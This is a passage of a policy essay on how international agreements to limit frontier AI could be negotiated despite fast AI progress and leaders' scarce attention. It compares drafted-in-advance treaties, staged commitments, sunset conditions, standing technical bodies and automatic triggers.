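The chance of at least one overlap rises from 53 per cent over two years to 78 per cent over four. AI systems change during negotiations, so governments can't safely wait as they could if the risk stayed the same.

The SALT I arms talks, which the invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed, opened in November 1969, and the American and Soviet leaders signed the resulting agreements in May 1972. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to draft a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025. It still could not take effect because governments had not settled an annex on sharing pathogens, according to The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026).

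*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives two rates for the pace of AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. The table applies both rates to the length of past negotiations.

| Negotiation | Time to an adopted text | Growth in the largest training runs | Gain from better algorithms |
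|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months from the accident | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| SALT I | 30 months | 43-fold | 16-fold |
| Pandemic Agreement | 41 months | 170-fold | 43-fold |

The rates date from early 2025 and are uncertain. For training runs between 2022 and 2024, the 90 per cent range was 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The rates also measure what goes into AI systems, and a system trained with 43 times the computing power is not 43 times as capable. But performance has improved quickly too. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on a set of hard science questions. Two years later, in less time than it took to negotiate SALT I, the best models outscored people who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant sciences.

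The last column matters most to a negotiator. Suppose the two sides start by agreeing to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. If the talks last as long as SALT I did, by the end developers could stay under the cap while training systems that would have needed 16 times as much computing power at the start. The negotiators would have to lower the cap, and may need to go back to their leaders.

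The balance between the two sides can also change during the talks. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates the American lead over China at about seven months, less than a quarter of the time SALT I took. A government that is ahead when talks begin may be behind when they end, and each change in the balance gives it a reason to rewrite its negotiators' instructions.

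Diplomacy could still be fast enough for AI, since governments moved quickly after Chernobyl. How long a negotiation takes depends partly on how hard the issues are and how much the governments want to finish.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also see an advantage in starting early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China might both promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country would rather be certain of 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than have a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, delay may make it less likely that a deal is in both countries' interests, as well as making the text out of date. But each side must believe that the winner would keep the promise.

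### Many decisions at once

The philosopher William MacAskill and his research colleague Fin Moorhouse focus mainly on a period when AI does much of the world's research. They think this could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what that might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that if he and the president had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

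But people would not think ten times as fast just because technology developed ten times as fast. So MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology developing at its historical speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A leader in a period of very fast change would face much the same shortage of attention. Institutions also have fixed timetables. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly in part because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

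Leaders in such a decade would face decisions about new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI's help, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds. These AI problems would crowd out one another. The prime minister in the earlier example had room for five problems, and all five could be about AI, leaving the agreement on foreign inspectors sixth. Leaders would therefore not necessarily spend more time on an AI agreement just because AI had become the most important subject in politics.

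How serious this is depends on whether such a decade is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within ten years, but they accept that AI progress could slow down.

They also raise the main objection to their own argument, that AI could give officials more capacity. AI "diplomats" could find deals that rivals now miss because negotiating takes too much time or because each side is hiding information. For example, a government might be willing to accept inspectors at most of its laboratories but fear that saying so would reveal where the secret ones are. Each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates could negotiate, report only the agreed terms and erase the rest.

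AI advisers could save officials a great deal of work, but leaders would gain less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck even with superintelligent advisers. They note that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that such advisers might not speed this up much. When they wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Politicians also tend to choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and might treat unwelcome advice from an AI system no better than they treat a human expert's.

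A government would also have to trust that its rival's AI delegate had forgotten what it learned, and verifying that may be as hard as verifying the agreement itself. Simon's rule about new units also applies to AI advisers. An adviser that settles 300 technical questions and brings the leader two is useful, but one that writes a briefing on every question takes up more of the leader's attention.

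### Texts drafted in advance

Governments can also design an agreement to take up less of their leaders' time. Chatham House proposes "off-the-shelf" treaties, which officials would draft in quiet periods and keep until a crisis or political change makes governments want them.

Before a crisis, governments would settle the scope of a text, its main duties, its technical language and, in general terms, how to handle violations. They would write it in modules so that leaders could adopt different parts for an AI-designed disease than for a banking failure. Existing bodies would enforce it wherever possible. The drafters of the Kigali Amendment held informal discussions alongside the official ones so that countries could explore ideas without committing themselves. Chatham House thinks the UN's dialogue on AI could do the same.

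Some preparations need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Chatham House also wants governments to practise with simulated crises and prepare to investigate the causes of incidents together. It suggests that countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar could host negotiations on neutral ground.

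The main objection is that a draft saves time only on the parts that governments are willing to discuss beforehand. The proposal makes early drafting easier by leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text. Governments' interests are likely to conflict on these questions, and a crisis gives leaders little time to settle them. Chatham House acknowledges that governments will still need the political will to use a draft when the time comes.

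The Pandemic Agreement shows what can go wrong. Member states adopted it in 2025 but left its annex on sharing pathogens for another year of negotiation. Under the annex, countries would quickly share information about dangerous pathogens in return for a fair share of the benefits, such as vaccines and treatments. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* reports that member states could not resolve key disagreements before the deadline. According to WHO, they gave themselves until May 2027, or a special session in 2026, to finish the annex.

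Negotiators worked on the annex for a year, so lack of attention does not easily explain the delay. They could have let the rest of the agreement take effect without it, as a modular design allows. But countries that share pathogens would then have lost much of their leverage over countries that make vaccines. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it put incident reports in the main text and access to chips in an annex.

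Drafts also go out of date. The test ban text of August 1962 was still usable a year later because nuclear explosions and seismographs had changed little. An AI text that names a computing limit would need specialists to revise it regularly, and somebody would have to pay them during years when few politicians care.

### Staged commitments

Governments could also begin with small promises and move towards strict limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty and a six-stage route to it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that only halting the development of superintelligence is safe enough.

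One proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the treaty's proposers expect most other countries to follow. Many leaders would then not have to focus on AI at the same time, although the countries that join later may resent rules they did not write.

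| Stage | What governments do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI; officials begin to track chips |
| 2 | The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on major systems and announce very large training runs beforehand |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them |
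| 4 | The treaty takes effect |
| 5 | Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | They build it with safeguards |

The American and Chinese governments have already taken small steps of this kind with their dialogue and incident channel. Officials could do most of the work within each stage, and the early stages would give both sides some practice before they had to risk much.

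However, a staged agreement needs leaders' attention several times, because they would have to approve at least the opening declaration, the limits and the final treaty. In the invented example, the chance that two leaders are both paying attention in at least three calendar quarters is only 3 per cent within two years and 17 per cent within four. Governments could agree at the outset that each stage starts automatically once officials certify the previous one. But leaders would then be accepting strict limits before anyone knew whether inspectors could check them, which is what stages are meant to avoid.

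The early stages also leave companies free to continue. Scher and colleagues warn that if governments wait, the spread of chips, new sources of supply or AI systems that speed up AI research could make reliable monitoring impossible. They describe the stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. A staged approach suits governments that are undecided and have several years. If they have less time, the limits may stop working before they finish building trust.

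### Agreed conditions for ending the limits

A leader may reject limits on AI because she cannot see how they would end. Without a rule for ending them, every proposal to relax a limit would also require another high-level negotiation. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly say how one country can leave.

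He considers several conditions for relaxing limits on AI and finds a problem with each.

| Limits relax when | Problem |
|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Companies prepare to expand on that date and lobby governments not to renew |
| Experts agree that the danger has fallen | Governments may weigh the dangers differently from the experts |
| AI causes few serious incidents | Somebody could stage incidents to keep the limits, and safety under limits does not prove safety without them |
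| A joint global project replaces competing developers | Countries may refuse to create an organisation that could become more powerful than they are |

Finke therefore recommends that the limits begin immediately and last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments cannot agree on those conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Leaders would not have to settle the conditions, the most technical question, before they sign.

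The objection is that this requires leaders to make a major decision on a date set five years earlier, without knowing what else will be happening then. A war in the fifth year could leave them no time to extend the agreement, and it would lapse even if everyone still wanted it. Limits that continue unless governments vote to end them would be safer, but a country might then fear that it could never get out. Renewal can be fragile even for an established treaty. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, for five years shortly before it was due to lapse. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

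Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice and would require a departing country to give up or disable its large clusters of chips. A short notice period makes it easier for a cautious leader to sign, but four months gives the other leaders little time to persuade her to stay or decide what to do next.

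### Standing bodies and automatic triggers

After leaders sign an agreement, a permanent staff of experts can keep its details up to date. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, a technical body would test AI systems, inspect data centres, and change definitions and computing limits as technology advanced. Its changes would take effect unless the agreement's governing council, which would begin with the United States and China, vetoed them, so governments would not need to approve each one.

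Chatham House proposes building on existing government AI safety institutes because they test models together and have agreements with leading companies. It would give them a formal role in crises and create teams of experts who could respond quickly across borders. But it expects these teams to start among allies who already share intelligence, which would leave out China.

Technical staff save leaders little time if the decisions are not really technical. Lowering a computing limit could cost a company billions of dollars, and its government would probably ask the council to veto the change. The draft treaty's procedure for accusations would also take up leaders' time. The accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines because AI changes quickly.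 The treaty also permits sabotage or military attacks as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, so no ambassador would answer such a complaint without asking the head of government. In such cases, a standing body could demand more of a leader's attention, and on its own timetable.

Automatic triggers would let governments make some decisions before a crisis, leaving fewer to make during it. The capital rules for the world's most important banks already work partly this way. Chatham House suggests that when an AI emergency meets set conditions, national authorities should gain the power to demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and activate international channels. Courts and public scrutiny would limit those powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half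 the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed marker, each advance may look too small to justify action.

Companies and agencies could also prepare their responses. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies say what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. If a power company planned to disconnect an AI system that a hospital expected to keep using, the two could discover the conflict before an emergency. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

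Some experimental evidence suggests that clear thresholds help cooperation. Mengesha cites games in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When players don't know how much they must pay, cooperation collapses, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. The level at which AI capability becomes dangerous is similarly uncertain. However, a treaty trigger only marks the point at which governments have promised to act, and the real danger may begin earlier or later.

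A trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms, which lead people to ignore it or demand a weaker one, while a trigger that is not sensitive enough lets the harm grow before anyone acts. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because these would leave them less room to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors, and warns that warning systems decay without steady funding and staff. Companies would also supply much of the evidence, so one that wanted to avoid tripping a trigger could measure its systems in a favourable way. Triggers are therefore best suited to steps that do limited damage if the alarm is false, such as notifying another government. Leaders are unlikely to sign a rule that would automatically halt their country's AI industry, and they might ignore it if they did.

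### What to do when governments aren't interested

Most of these designs need people to work on them while leaders are thinking about something else. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone describes three ways to make progress in such periods. She attributes the recent swings in interest to changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI. Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks.

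One path is to increase interest by giving politicians better arguments or by persuading the public, who may then put pressure on them. This assumes that important people would care more if they knew more. Whittlestone thinks the assumption is reasonable but has limits. A government may understand the danger and still care more about its lead in AI.

Another approach is to accept the current level of interest and find policies that reduce AI risks while serving goals politicians already have. AI-assisted vaccine research could help the economy and protect people against engineered diseases. A government institute that tracks AI capabilities could inform industrial policy and national security as well as safety. Preparing for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure makes sense whether or not a minister worries about human extinction. Whittlestone insists that the benefits must be genuine, because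 advocates should not disguise a safety policy as something else.

Ordinary departments can run these policies with little attention from leaders. But the policies are easy to agree on partly because they do not require a country to slow down or admit inspectors. They could reduce the damage from an AI accident and provide the specialists that an agreement would need. They could also let a government feel it has dealt with the problem.

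The remaining path is to prepare regulations now for a time when interest rises, whether because of a change of government, a striking new capability or a serious failure. Whittlestone would pursue all three paths together, with the work divided among different organisations. This makes sense because nobody knows which obstacle will be overcome first. Arguments may help if leaders have not understood the risk, and if they suddenly want to act, draft regulations may help.

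Preparation works best when someone in government is responsible for the draft. The American test ban draft of 1962 had official standing because a government agency had prepared it. A private research institute wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence. It can work out how inspectors would count chips, but it cannot tell the Chinese government what the US government would sign.
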